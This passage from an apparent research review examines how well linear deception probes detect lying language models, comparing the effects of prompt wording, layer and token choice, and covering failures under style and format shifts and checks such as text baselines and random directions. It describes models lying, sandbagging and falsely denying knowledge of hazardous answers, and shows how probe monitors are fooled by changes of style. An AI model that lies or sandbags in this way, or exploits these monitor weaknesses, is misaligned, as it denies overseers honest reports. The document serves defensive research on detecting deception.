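Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the layer and tokens matter compared with the training data. Their paper first appeared in February 2026 as *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. They trained 2,000 probes to distinguish replies after an honest system prompt from the same replies after a deceptive one, and varied four things: the wording of the two prompts, the set of facts in the replies, the tokens and the layer. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. For a choice with options $k$, each used by $n_k$ probes with an average AUROC of $\bar{A}_k$, the share is

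$$\frac{\sum_k n_k\,(\bar{A}_k - \bar{A})^2}{\sum_j (A_j - \bar{A})^2}$$

where $A_j$ is the AUROC of probe $j$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average over all probes.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma 2 9B they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42 (48%, 60% and 74% of the model's depth), and most sweeps peak in or near that range. If those three layers had average AUROCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71, adding an early layer averaging 0.50 would make the variance between layers more than a hundred times as large. The study therefore shows that the exact layer matters little within the productive range, but it provides no evidence about layers outside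 it.

The token options were narrow too: the first five tokens of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the chat-template tokens. The researchers always averaged over the selected tokens, so the comparison didn't include taking a maximum or using learned weights. The 0.6% share can't be extended to tasks where the evidence is in a single word or where a document has a million tokens.

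The prompts, in contrast, varied widely. Some described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and some control pairs weren't about deception. If the 2,000 probes included those control pairs, the pairs would have increased the prompts' share. It is still plausible that wording matters most, because the two prompts define what the probe learns to detect.

Better prompts gave moderate gains. On Gemma, the default pair of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single pair, chosen on validation data, had 0.721. Picking the best pair separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers call this figure a ceiling because they picked the pairs on the test data, which introduces the same selection error as a layer sweep.

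To see how much of a ranking of 16 probes was luck, researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. Someone building a probe can use the same test to check their choice of layer.

Al Zami and colleagues found that the choice of layer greatly affected a probe's performance on one dataset in Liars' Bench, a benchmark of honest and dishonest answers by language models. In this dataset, Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that it knows them. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions at layer 20 of 80 had an AUROC of 0.109, meaning that it scored the honest answer above the lie in about 89% of pairs. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 had an AUROC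 of 0.936.

Layer 20 is at 25% of the model's depth, well below the range that Natarajan and colleagues tried on Gemma, so the two results don't conflict. The layer-40 probe still caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.936 because the lies could generally score higher than the honest answers in the same dataset and still fall below the threshold, which was set on other text.

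### Failures on new formats and styles

Probes that do well on data like their training data often fail elsewhere, for instance on long inputs or on models trained to keep a secret. The cause may be the choice of layer or tokens, or it may be the training data. Researchers can check by training a probe at another location on the same data, or by changing the training data at the same location.

In 2026 a forum author trained deception probes on role-play dialogues and tested them on sandbagging. On five small models the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The role-play replies are free-form dialogue, but the sandbagging replies are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. The author suspected that averaging over the whole reply made the probes sensitive to this difference in format.

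The follow-up used 912 sandbagging replies and Llama-3.2-3B. Each reply appeared in two versions, the original and one that gave the same choice after the fixed words "After considering the question, my answer is". One probe averaged activations over the whole reply, and another averaged them over only the final four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change in AUROC |
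|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting helped one probe and hurt the other, and the two changes differ by 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.448). The author had chosen the four-token window on a different model and fixed the analysis in advance, so selection error is unlikely to explain the difference.

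This shows that the choice of tokens affects how a probe reacts to format, but it doesn't show that format alone caused the failure. The fixed sentence also removes the reply's reasoning, which may have contained real evidence of sandbagging. In an earlier trial on Gemma-2-9B, the rewriting barely changed the result for whole replies. Reading the last four tokens avoided the reversed ranking on the original replies, but an AUROC of 0.577 is close to chance, so the choice of tokens can't have been the only problem.

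*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested how style and layer affect deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes read the last token of the reply and had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary data. When Kumar changed the style of the text in eight ways, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly below chance, on the largest.

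More varied training data solved most of this problem. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest. The activations therefore contained a signal that worked across styles, but training on one style did not favor that signal over ones specific to the style.

Transfer between kinds of deception was a harder problem, and here Kumar tested directly whether the layer was to blame. The comparison used three versions of each probe:

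- the original probe, at the layer that was best for its own training data
- the same weights, applied at the layer that was best for the new data
- a new probe, trained on the old data at the layer that was best for the new data

The second version isn't a fair test by itself, because the direction that represents a concept can change between layers. If the layer were the cause, the third version should have done much better than the first, but it did slightly worse, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the largest. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception lie along different directions, so a probe for one kind misses another at any layer. The choice of token could still be a cause, since all the probes read the last token.

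A sweep over layers is little help in choosing one when every score is near 1. On the ordinary data, for example, the best layers in the four models were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, which range from 31% to 97% of the depth.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* separates the effect of the layer from that of the training data in a different way. In the simple version of its role-play test, true answers follow an ordinary system prompt and false answers follow a prompt for a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the stricter version, both answers follow the character's prompt. Moving the layer-4 probe to layer 22 helped in the simple version, but in the stricter one its AUROC fell from 0.472 to 0.438. The later layer made the prompt easier to recognise, which could have looked like better lie detection in the sweep.

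New training data did help. Two of the study's probes read the same end-of-turn marker at layer 20. The first learned from true and false statements of fact. The second also learned from questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the model could not both obey and tell the truth. On the strict version of these questions, the first probe scored 0.885 and the second 0.976. In another test, where only the false answer followed the formatting instructions, the first scored 0.105 and the second 1. The first probe had evidently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth, and the added data corrected this without a change of layer.

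Some failures would probably occur whichever layer and tokens a probe reads. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to answer whether they had lied, which lets the detector use every layer and token. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise.

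### Checks that expose a bad location

A text-only baseline is the first check to run because it needs no activations. The builder trains a simple classifier on word counts, using the same examples and folds as the probe. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may be relying on the same surface cues. Training a probe on the average of the token embeddings, at layer 0, is almost the same test. If this probe scores as high as one trained at layer 16, the test has detected no benefit from the layers in between.

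In Al Zami and colleagues' study, the model denied knowing the answer in 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that just checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916, close to the layer-40 probe's 0.936. The forum experiment has a similar weakness, since a score based only on which dataset each question came from reached 0.946. Even when a text-only baseline does poorly, probes can fail on new data. One such baseline scored below 0.5 on data from one of Kumar's models, but the probes still failed when the style changed.

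Shuffling the labels shows how high a score chance alone can produce. The builder assigns labels at random, repeats the whole selection, including the layer sweep, and records the best score. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range to compare with the real result. If the examples come in matched pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs. With 100 examples per class and no signal, the score has a standard error of 0.041. The best of 32 independent layers would then average about 0.585, so a sweep that peaks at 0.58 is no evidence that the probe works.

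Shuffling the labels can't reveal that a probe relies on punctuation or topic, because it breaks the link between the labels and those cues too. Comparing the probe with random directions is more useful. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same answers along 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and the middle 95% of the AUROCs extended up to 0.926. When a random direction can score that high, the two classes differ in some large and obvious way, so a trained probe's AUROC of 0.936 is little evidence that it detects lying.

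An untrained copy of the model is another useful comparison. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, the largest advantage for an intermediate layer was 0.202, but a randomly initialised copy of the same network had a similar curve across layers. The peak therefore came from the network's design rather than its training.

A map of token scores can show which tokens drive a probe's result. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that colours each token of a conversation by its score. For a linear probe with mean pooling, the result is the average of the token scores, so the map accounts for all of it. High scores on template tokens or punctuation suggest that the mask used to select tokens is wrong. High scores on the first word of a reply, before the model has stated anything, suggest that the probe is detecting the instructions.

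In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe with the default prompts flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies rated it honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe detects departures from what the role calls for. A score map can't show whether they are right. Attention carries information from the system prompt into every token of the reply, so a high score on a word doesn't mean that the word itself is the evidence.

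The best way to separate the effect of context from that of wording is to hold one of them fixed. If the same answer appears in different contexts, any difference in score must come from the context. Most of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did well on such a test, though a probe can pass it without detecting lies. When different answers appear in the same context, as in the strict role-play test, a probe can only tell them apart by reacting to the answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on that test with Llama 3.3 70B.

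To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They had built one probe from role-play by honest and deceptive characters, some of whom deny what they know. Its AUROC was 0.912 on the full dataset but 0.721 on the identical replies, where random directions reached 0.733, so most of its apparent success had come from recognising denials.

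A second direction did better on the identical replies. The researchers built it by having the model give the same denial after questions it could answer and questions nobody could, then taking the difference of means. It scored 0.793 and beat the random directions at 15 of the 16 layers they tried. The layer-40 probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, so it too detected more than wording. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so part of the signal could come from the questions' topics.

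The test data should also include everyday text. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that its deception probe fired far less on ordinary replies unrelated to deception, and warned that the probe may partly detect text about deception. A builder who tests only on scenarios that tempt the model to lie would miss this, and would set the threshold using text quite unlike most of what the monitor will process.
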